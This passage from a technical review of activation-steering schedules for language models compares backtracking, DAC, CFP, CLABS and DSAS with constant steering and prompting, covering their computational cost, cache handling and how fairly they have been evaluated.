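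Steering then continues to the end of the answer at a fixed strength, which is the estimated probability times a constant. With an estimate of 0.45 and a constant of 60, the strength is 27. If the alarm comes at token 14, the software keeps the first four tokens and steers everything after them. The method has no budget, since the threshold alone determines how many tokens it steers.

The main test used Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA. The score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones.

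| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 |
| Constant strength on every answer | 76.11 |
| Full method | 80.56 |
| Full method, same strength for every flagged answer | 82.08 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.55 |
| No backtracking | 62.11 |
| Backtracking to the start of the answer | 81.60 |
| Check after the full answer, then start again | 81.96 |

Removing backtracking hurt performance more than any other change. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after a problem appears is often too late, which agrees with the grammar experiments of Klerings and colleagues. Adapting the strength to each answer did not help here, although it did help on the multiple-choice version of the test. Going back to the start worked slightly better than going back ten tokens, but required regenerating more text.

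The comparison with the unsteered model is less certain. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, the method should steer almost nothing, so its score should be close to the unsteered model's 66.50, but the score in the appendix is 54.86. If 54.86 is the right baseline for this setup, steering without backtracking helped a little instead of doing harm.

The method was also less selective than its name suggests. At a threshold of 0.4, it flagged 304 answers within the first ten tokens, 94 in the next ten and only 9 later. Checks begin at the tenth token, so about three quarters of the flagged answers restarted from the beginning with steering on. With the threshold at zero, every answer restarts this way, and the score was 78.16. Steering only after an answer was flagged raised the score by just 2.4 points.

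## Running a schedule inside the decoding loop

Apart from backtracking, nearly all the schedules so far can run in the same decoding loop, each with its own rule for the steering strength. The loop below steers the output of one layer, ℓ, starting at the last prompt token.

```
fill the cache with every prompt token except the last
x = last prompt token
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    h = state of x after layer ℓ
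    α = RULE(t, h, history)
    h = h + α v
    P = next-token prediction from the layers above ℓ
    x = token picked from P
    add h, α, P and x to history
    stop if x ends the answer
```

As each layer processes x, it also stores x's keys and values in the cache. The rules need different inputs, which become available at different times:

| Rule | Input | When the input is available |
|---|---|---|
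| Constant, decay, Prefix Steering | t | Before the step |
| Random gate | A random number | Before the step |
| Projection rules, DSAS, CFP | h | At layer ℓ, just before the push |
| CLABS | h and earlier errors | At layer ℓ, just before the push |
| Entropy gates | P from the previous step | Before the step |
| DAC | This step's P, without steering and with a trial push | After two full predictions |

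### What the software knows when it steers

When the software adds the vector, it has h but can't yet compute P, because P depends on that addition. Eshraghi and colleagues steer after the 16th layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the last 16 have yet to run when the software evaluates the gate. A rule based on alignment needs only h, so it fits into a single pass.

When steering acts at only one layer, earlier pushes don't directly affect the alignment score at that layer. A push after layer 16 changes the cached keys and values only from layer 17 upwards, while a new token's state at layer 16 depends only on layers up to 16. The score is therefore the same as an unsteered model would give for the same text. CLABS corrects for recent drift, but its own pushes affect the score only once they have changed the words.

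DSAS usually steers many layers, so its classifiers, which were trained on unsteered states, receive states that lower layers have already steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since a token already moved away from toxicity gets a lower score and is therefore steered less. Training the classifiers with steering on, as in their jointly trained version, removes the mismatch. That version lowered toxicity further on Gemma 2 2B, from 2.3% to between 0.9% and 1.6%, but gave slightly to moderately higher toxicity on both Qwen models, so the mismatch doesn't seem to matter much.

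Rules based on entropy or KL divergence need P itself. The decoder can run the step again or use the value from the previous step, as the entropy gates in *Right Token, Right Time* do. The delay causes the most trouble at the start of an answer, where the previous prediction is for the last prompt token. That token is often part of the chat template, and the prediction for it reveals little about how the answer will begin. DAC usually steers hardest at the first few tokens, so a delayed version would need a preset strength for the first one.

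Repeating a decoding step at a different strength sometimes requires rerunning only part of the model. Zhao and colleagues steer layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. The first 16 layers give the same result at every candidate strength, so the software could compute them once and repeat only the rest. DAC allows almost no reuse because it adds vectors to the attention heads in every layer.

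### Clean and steered caches

DAC compares a steered prediction with an unsteered one, but "unsteered" can mean two things after the first token. The software can compute that prediction from a clean cache, built without steering, or from the actual cache, which contains the effects of earlier steering. Both caches cover the same text.

In a made-up example, the next word can only be English or Italian. The Italian word has a 10% probability with a clean cache, 80% with the steered cache and no new push, and 90% with the steered cache and the trial push.

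| Cache for the unsteered prediction | Unsteered | With trial push | KL | DAC strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 90% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Steered | 80% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The strengths assume that the cutoff keeps both words. The second comparison isolates the effect of a push at this step. The first also includes the effects of earlier pushes stored in the cache, so DAC would keep steering strongly even though the model would probably continue in Italian without another push. The steered cache therefore suits DAC's purpose better.

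The difference could be large in practice, because changes to a cache can be enough to steer a model. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) get small models to reason step by step with a single edit to the cache and no later changes to the hidden states.

Scalena and colleagues define the two predictions as the outputs of an unsteered model and of a copy steered at strength 2, both given the question and the tokens so far. Taken literally, this requires three caches for the answer: one never steered, one steered at 2 throughout, and one steered at the strengths DAC actually applied. But their description of the method does not mention the cache, and it is unclear what their public code does. Anyone who reimplements DAC has to choose how to handle the cache, and two versions that both seem to follow the paper could produce quite different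 strengths.

The steered-cache version needs only one lasting cache, but the software has to discard the keys and values from the unsteered and trial runs. Many implementations add to the cache every time the model runs, so without this cleanup the cache would contain three entries for the newest token, two of them computed at strengths other than the final one.

Serving software can make it difficult to keep separate caches. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, has no public interface for handling its cache directly, according to an answer in the forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*. It does reuse the cache between requests whose prompts begin with identical text. This is safe for a schedule that starts at the last prompt token, because all the earlier tokens are unsteered. If steering covers the whole prompt, two requests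 with the same text but different strengths need different caches, and software that matched them by text alone would reuse one request's steered cache for the other.

### What each rule costs

The table lists the computation each rule adds to constant steering and the settings it needs besides the direction and the layers. Here d is the number of entries in a hidden state.

| Rule | Extra work per token | Settings |
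|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Strength |
| Prefix Steering | None | Strength, number of tokens |
| Linear or exponential decay | Almost none | Starting strength, decay length |
| Target or mirror projection | One inner product | Boundary, target or multiplier |
| DSAS | 2d + 2 operations per steered layer | Global strength, number of principal directions, accuracy threshold, control text |
| CFP | One inner product | Strength, budget |
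| CLABS | One inner product, a few other operations and a random draw | Strength, budget, target alignment, two gains, memory rate |
| DAC, one property | One or two forward passes | Trial strength, cap, cutoff |
| DAC, k properties | k or k + 1 forward passes | The same three |
| KL limit at every token | Up to one forward pass per candidate strength | Candidate strengths, limit |

When DAC steers one property, it runs an unsteered pass, a trial pass and a final pass for each token. If the chosen strength is exactly 0 or 2 and all the passes use the same cache, DAC needs only the first two, because one of them has already produced the final prediction. Each further property adds a trial pass. The unsteered and trial passes can run in parallel, but the final pass has to wait for them.

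The inner product in CFP's gate takes 2d operations, which is 4,608 for Gemma 2 2B and 8,192 for Llama 3.1 8B. Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes 5 to 16 billion operations per token, so the gate adds about a millionth of that. Steering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with DSAS adds about 120,000 operations, or about 24 millionths of a forward pass.

These counts are arithmetically correct but understate the delay. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of constant steering with software built on vLLM, running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000 graphics card and intervening at every token. The steering vectors were all zeros, so they could not change the length of the answers. The table shows tokens per second.

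| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Adding one vector at one layer takes about 1,500 additions, less than a millionth of the operations in a forward pass for this model. Yet it slowed generation by 4% to 14%. Most of the delay must come from intercepting the hidden states and starting extra operations on the GPU. An inner product could add a similar kind of overhead, so the operation count is a poor way to predict how much slower CFP would run.

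Xu and colleagues call the overhead modest, which is fair for large batches, but three vectors slowed a single short request by about a third. Even zero vectors cause a delay, so Prefix Steering saves time after its last steered token only if the software stops intercepting the states instead of adding zero to them.

None of these timings include a rule that computes its own strength or the extra passes that DAC needs. On a server already at full capacity, two or three passes per token would cut throughput to roughly a half or a third. A single request could slow down less, because a graphics card often spends much of each step loading the model's weights and can use them for two predictions at once.

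The choice of software can affect speed more than any of this. When steering all layers and generating long answers in batches, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two older steering libraries. For a single long request, EasySteer was only about twice as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng, so most of its advantage comes from handling many requests together.

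### Different strengths in one batch

A server saves time by processing tokens from many requests in one forward pass. With constant steering, it could add the same vector to every row of the batch, but a schedule requires a separate strength for each row, and the software has to track each request's step count and history. Some requests may also still be processing their prompts and contribute many tokens to the pass, while others contribute one.

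*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, does this bookkeeping by looking up where each request's tokens begin and end in every pass, then applying a request's steering only to its own tokens. In a benchmark that copied hidden states out of the model but did not include steering, the plugin ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM. A rule that computes its inner product on the graphics card doesn't need to copy the states out.

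When a model is large, several graphics cards may share the work of each layer. vLLM-Lens applies the push on every card, since each has its own copy of the residual stream. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also steers inside the shared forward pass, on models up to Llama 3.1 70B, and keeps the normal cache and a single pass per token. Rules that use only t or h should work in the same design. For a random gate or CLABS, all the cards must use the same random draw, or some would steer a token and others would not.

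DAC is harder to batch because, at a given step, some requests may finish after two passes while others need a third. The server can make the finished requests wait, which wastes time, or let them move on to the next token, which complicates scheduling.

### How much tuning remains

The claim that DAC needs no careful tuning of α largely held on Mistral 7B, where the trial strength and the cap stayed the same for every property. But DAC replaced only a small search, because the best constants in the two-property tests were close together. Vectors on a different scale would require some tuning again.

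A rule that removes the need to tune the strength still leaves the layer to be chosen. When Belitsky and colleagues tuned constant steering as a baseline, they tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 3 at three to seven middle layers, for a total of 9 to 21 settings per model. Such a rule would reduce this to three to seven. DAC avoids choosing a layer by steering all of them, but constant steering can do that too.

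The gates save less of the tuning work. Eshraghi and colleagues first chose the largest strength for each model and target that preserved fluency on the calibration examples. They then calibrated each gate to its budget by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible settings. Eight rounds on 100 examples would require 800 answers for each budget. The procedure is automatic, but it doesn't determine which budget a behaviour needs. CLABS's target alignment, gains and memory rate stayed the same across both models and all three targets, which suggests that these settings transfer reasonably well.

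In the toxicity tests of DSAS, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered every layer, regardless of its classifier's accuracy. In the banana demonstration, where accuracy varied more between layers, they steered only layers whose classifiers were more than 75% accurate. They also varied the global strength from 0 to 10. At a strength of 1, adding DSAS preserved the model's ability but left slightly more toxicity than the original method did. The larger reductions in toxicity came from raising the strength, which DSAS does not set.

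## Whether schedules keep the behaviour and lose less fluency

Most schedules, like decay, apply less steering in total than a constant strength with the same peak. Outperforming that constant is therefore weak evidence that varying the strength helps, because a lower constant strength might have done just as well.

### Three fairer comparisons

A researcher can make the test fairer in three ways:

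- At equal average strength: measure the schedule's average coefficient over the answers, then run a constant at that value.
- At equal behavioural shift: adjust both methods until they change the behaviour by the same amount, then compare the damage. One can also equalise the damage and compare the behaviour.
- Along the whole trade-off curve: run both methods at many strengths and plot behaviour against quality.

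The numbers in the next table are invented. The behaviour score runs from 0 to 100, and lower perplexity is better.

| Steering | Average strength | Behaviour score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Constant 1.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 26 |
| Constant 2 | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Constant 3 | 3 | 75 | 38 |
| Constant 4 | 4 | 80 | 45 |
| Decay from 4 | 2 | 50 | 28 |
| Decay from 6 | 3 | 75 | 34 |

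Text generated with a steering strength that decays from 4 looks far more fluent than text generated with a constant strength of 4. It is also slightly more fluent than text from a constant strength of 2, which has the same average, but it shows less of the behaviour. A constant strength of 1.5 matches the decay schedule's behaviour score and gives more fluent text, with a perplexity of 26 compared with 28 for the schedule.

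Comparing the schedules across the full range of strengths changes the conclusion again. Decay from a strength of 6 reaches a behaviour score of 75 with a perplexity of 34, while a constant strength reaches the same score with a perplexity of 38. In this example, a constant strength is better for a mild change in behaviour and decay is better for a strong one. A test at a single strength would show only one of these results.

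Matching average strength is a poor way to compare very short schedules with constant steering. If Prefix Steering acts on one token of a 512-token answer, its average strength is 1/512 of its peak. Constant steering that weak would probably do nothing, so outperforming it on behaviour would show little. Matching the behavioural shift works better, although it requires a reliable behaviour score.

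Both methods also need equally thorough tuning. On 50 tuning examples, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so trying many schedule settings makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. A separate test set removes this luck from the final score, but a baseline tuned over only a few strengths may still miss its best one.

### Seven schedules on OLMo 3 7B

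Zhu and Zhu compared seven schedules on OLMo 3 7B: prefixes of one and five tokens, constant steering, linear decay, exponential decay, DAC and ACT. They used the same five tasks (safety, sentiment, politeness and the two answer formats) and the same measures of ability as in their main experiments.

The short prefixes were competitive on all five tasks. Steering five tokens produced more of the target behaviour than steering one, but generally preserved less ability. Constant steering and the other schedules produced more of the behaviour than the short prefixes in several settings, but none consistently beat the prefixes on both behaviour and ability. The paper presents these results as a plot, without a table of scores.

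How much this says about each schedule depends on how Zhu and Zhu set it:

| Schedule | Rule for the strength | Source of the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, one token, five tokens | The same value at each steered token | Best of four strengths on 50 tuning examples |
| Linear decay | Falls from the starting value to zero | Length of the decay not stated |
| Exponential decay | Falls to 37% of the starting value after 128 tokens | Fixed at 128 |
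| DAC | KL divergence, capped at 2 | Original paper |
| ACT | 12 × (1 − p_t) | Original paper |

In the last row, p_t is a classifier's score for how far the token already shows the behaviour.

For the tuned schedules, Zhu and Zhu searched over the four strengths and nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth. They then used the same layer for constant steering and for the prefixes. This makes the comparison cleaner because only the duration and strength differ, but the best layer for brief steering may not be the best for longer steering.

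Two schedules chosen under the 80% rule can differ both in how much of the behaviour they produce and in how much ability they lose. Because the comparison matches neither quantity exactly, it is hard to say which schedule is better when each is ahead on one measure.

The comparison doesn't match average strength either. Exponential decay averages 25% of its starting strength over a 512-token answer, the limit for the safety, sentiment and politeness tasks. Over a mathematical solution of 4,096 tokens, the limit for the formatting tasks, it averages only 3%. The strengths available for constant steering were ten times apart, so none was a quarter of another. Some of the benefit of decay, or of stopping early, could therefore come from a total amount of steering that was never tested with a constant strength.

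The settings for DAC and ACT are hard to interpret because the effect of a coefficient of 2 or 12 depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Suppose the average hidden state has length 50 and is at right angles to the steering direction. If the vector has length one, a coefficient of 2 turns the state by about 2 degrees, and a coefficient of 12 turns it by about 13. If the vector is as long as the average state, the same coefficients turn it by about 63 and 85 degrees. Read literally, the appendix seems to describe vectors of length one, which would make DAC's cap very low.

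Zhu and Zhu could reasonably answer that DAC is meant to work without tuning, so using its default settings is a fair test of that claim. They took only the coefficient rule from ACT and applied it to a difference-of-means vector. The comparison therefore shows how well the two published rules transfer to a new model and a new kind of vector, but not how well they could work after retuning.

The results for short prefixes fit DAC's own pattern, which concentrates steering on the first few tokens. A five-token prefix may therefore approximate DAC without extra forward passes. Unlike the prefix, DAC can steer again later in the answer if the behaviour needs it, but none of the five tasks seems to need much of this later steering.

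### The other tests by the same standard

The table lists what earlier tests held equal when comparing schedules with constant steering. Tests most often left the schedule unrestricted when they kept constant steering at full strength.

| Schedule | What the test held equal | Models | Advantage over constant steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decay | Starting strength | Mistral 7B | Less damage, but also less steering |
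| DAC with two properties | Nothing; fixed schedules used their best strengths | Mistral 7B | Best trade-off in most cases |
| Target and mirror projection | A minimum level of coherence | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.6 27B | None that is consistent |
| DSAS | Limits on damage, and whole curves | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B | Less toxicity in all nine comparisons |
| Learned strengths | A coherence score of 80 | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 to 12 points with one steered layer, almost none with all layers |
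| CFP and CLABS | Share of steered tokens, between gates only | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Much better fluency, against a constant at full strength |

The evidence is strongest for DSAS. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues plotted whole trade-off curves, and DSAS improved the curve of each steering method they combined it with. Some of their results at a single strength also show reductions in both toxicity and damage. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, adding DSAS to Contrastive Activation Addition reduced toxicity and lowered perplexity from 15.5 to 14.8, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 51.8%.

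When a method does better on both behaviour and fluency, it hardly matters which one is held equal in the test. But these curves cover only one behaviour, toxicity, in models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the perplexity they show is for Wikipedia sentences, not the steered completions.

The tests of CFP and CLABS leave out an important baseline, constant steering at the gate's average strength. Eshraghi and colleagues used one strength for every method, and it was clearly too high for constant steering on AlpacaEval instructions, where it nearly doubled Gemma's perplexity. A gate with half the budget has half the average strength, so the fair comparison for toxicity in Gemma is a constant of −17.5 instead of −35.

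Comparisons among the gates don't have this problem, because they all steer about the same share of tokens. In their test of CLABS's components on Gemma 2 2B, Eshraghi and colleagues also measured perplexity:

| Gate | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Constant probability of steering | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Memory only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current alignment only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
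| Full CLABS | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The gates that reduced toxicity more also raised perplexity less. To match CLABS's reduction, the gate with a constant probability would have to steer more, which would presumably raise its perplexity further. This is good evidence that choosing the right tokens helps, but the comparison doesn't include constant steering at a lower strength.

The main tests of these gates also measure behaviour and quality on different texts. The behaviour scores come from continuations of up to 128 tokens, generated from toxic or neutral prompts at a temperature of 0.1 (close to greedy decoding). The quality scores come from answers to instructions, with up to 256 tokens per answer and a temperature of 0.7. So the findings that CLABS keeps about 90% of the emotion shift and most of the fluency come from different kinds of text.

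All of these results depend on text length. Constant steering can do more damage the longer it continues, as in the ten-turn conversations of Herbster and colleagues, where replies became repetitive. Short tests may therefore understate the benefit of a schedule. But they may also overstate how well steering only a short prefix works, since its effect could fade in a long answer. The MATH-500 tasks allow much longer texts, but they test for the target behaviour only in the last line.

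Nearly all of these tests were run by the people who designed the schedule. The closest thing to a replication is a test in which a rival group uses the method as a baseline. Zhu and Zhu did this with DAC and ACT, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did it with MERA, CAST and AlphaSteer, using the best configuration they found for each. Eshraghi and colleagues tested the entropy signal of Hu, Zhang and colleagues but not the full method. These tests are useful, but a group has less reason to get the best results from a rival's method than from its own.

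### When a constant or a prompt does as well

Several of the earlier results are less favourable to schedules when the comparison is with constant steering at a well-chosen strength. The projection rules of Herbster and colleagues had no consistent advantage, and DAC usually did worse than the best constant strength in the single examples from Scalena and colleagues. Steering all layers erased most of the benefit of Heyman and Vandeputte's learned strengths. Halving a constant strength erased most of the accuracy advantage of Bao and colleagues' four-token vectors in the larger models.

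Adding one more baseline can remove much of a schedule's apparent advantage, although these results don't show that a constant strength is always enough.

A prompt is an even simpler alternative, since it requires no access to the hidden states. Zhu and Zhu gave each model a short system prompt, such as "Respond politely and respectfully." Across their four models, prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over safety. They also cite earlier studies in which prompting offered a better trade-off than steering every token, which was one of their reasons for trying short prefixes.

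Eshraghi and colleagues put more work into their prompts, refining them over several rounds and keeping those that worked best on held-out text. CFP and CLABS still produced a larger behavioural shift than the prompts, except at the smallest budgets. However, both models tested were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In one example, the model was prompted for a sad continuation of "Nothing but net. He got a" and wrote about a boy's perfect score on a mathematics test and his proud parents. An instruction-tuned model would probably have followed the prompts better.

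The emotion prompts harmed answers to ordinary instructions less than the gates did at half budget. The table shows the results for fear in Gemma 2 2B. It includes another gate that Eshraghi and colleagues tested, which steers the tokens whose hidden states a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct most accurately, regardless of the target behaviour.

| Method | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
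|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 24.1 | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| CLABS | 25.4 | 44.6 | 46.2 |
| CFP | 27.1 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Reconstruction gate | 30.2 | 47.3 | 47.1 |

The prompt came close to parity with the unsteered model. It also produced less fear than CFP or CLABS at this budget, so the method that did less damage again had the weaker effect. Among the gates, those with better perplexity had lower win rates. The differences in win rate are about as large as the standard deviations (2.6 to 2.7 points), so the exact order may be chance. Still, CLABS's better fluency did not make its answers more useful here.

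### What the measures miss

Perplexity can be low even when a model fails badly by repeating itself. Suppose a model writes 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 40 and then repeats one word 80 times. If the scoring model gives each repetition a probability of 95%, the perplexity of the whole text is about 2.2, far lower than that of good prose. Measures such as rep-3 and distinct-2 detect this repetition. In the AlpacaEval tests, constant steering raised both repetition and perplexity, so perplexity still showed the loss of fluency there.

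The opposite error happens with unusual but well-written text, such as a frightened answer to a cooking question, which is improbable however well the model writes it. The effect of style can be estimated by prompting the model to write in the same style without steering. In Gemma 2 2B, the fear prompt raised perplexity from 23.0 to 24.1, while constant steering towards fear raised it to 48.6. Fearful style alone therefore seems to explain little of the increase under steering, although the prompted answers may have contained less fear than the steered ones.

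Perplexity also depends heavily on the setup. Unsteered Gemma 2 2B has a perplexity of 8.4 in the test of CLABS's components and 23.0 on AlpacaEval. The two tests use different prompts, lengths and sampling temperatures, so a two-point gap in one is not comparable to a two-point gap in the other.

The perplexity gap that Scalena and colleagues use is a poor measure of fluency because it is not computed on the steered model's own answer. Nonsense in Italian could therefore score better than fluent English.

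Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure fluency directly. A model can pick the right multiple-choice option and still write clumsy prose, or it can reason correctly and be marked wrong because steering changed the format of its answer. Accuracy does capture some damage when the model has to reason at length. On MMLU-Pro, Zhu and Zhu allowed up to 1,024 tokens per answer, and constant steering acted on all of them. But they measured steering's side effects only by accuracy, so their comparison of seven schedules gives no direct evidence about fluency.

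Answers can also stay fluent while becoming less useful. On AlpacaEval, the prompt against toxicity left Gemma's perplexity almost unchanged, at 23.5, but GPT-5 mini rated the prompted answers above the unsteered ones only 42.4% of the time. Constant steering did slightly better on this comparison, even though it raised perplexity to 41.2. The prompt's long list of safety rules may have made Gemma follow the AlpacaEval instructions less closely.

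Behaviour scores can also mislead, because a classifier can respond to particular words. When the prompt asked for a fearful continuation of "Let's be friends!!", the model wrote "I'm scared!", which names the emotion but contains little else. In an example of toxicity reduction, the model was given a bitter, obscene complaint about a gaming community. Without steering, it continued with more swearing. With CFP, it wrote that the community was full of "drama queens/kings". The insults are milder but the contempt remains, so a classifier that reacts mainly to swear words would overstate the change.

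Model judges can consider the whole response, but the result depends on the question they are given. Zhu and Zhu used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the judge and did not tell it which schedule had produced a response. It counted empty or unintelligible responses as failures. For safety, it accepted any refusal of a harmful request, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and only its performance on exam questions could reveal the problem. The judge also gave a yes-or-no label, which makes over-steering hard to detect because a grovelling reply counted as polite just as a courteous one did.

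Human checks are rare, apart from the one annotator who checked the judge used by Gao and colleagues. Scalena and colleagues suggest using human ratings to check their automatic scores in a larger study. The two language models that Eshraghi and colleagues used as judges broadly agreed on which gates did best when steering to reduce toxicity, but two models can share a bias that human readers don't have.
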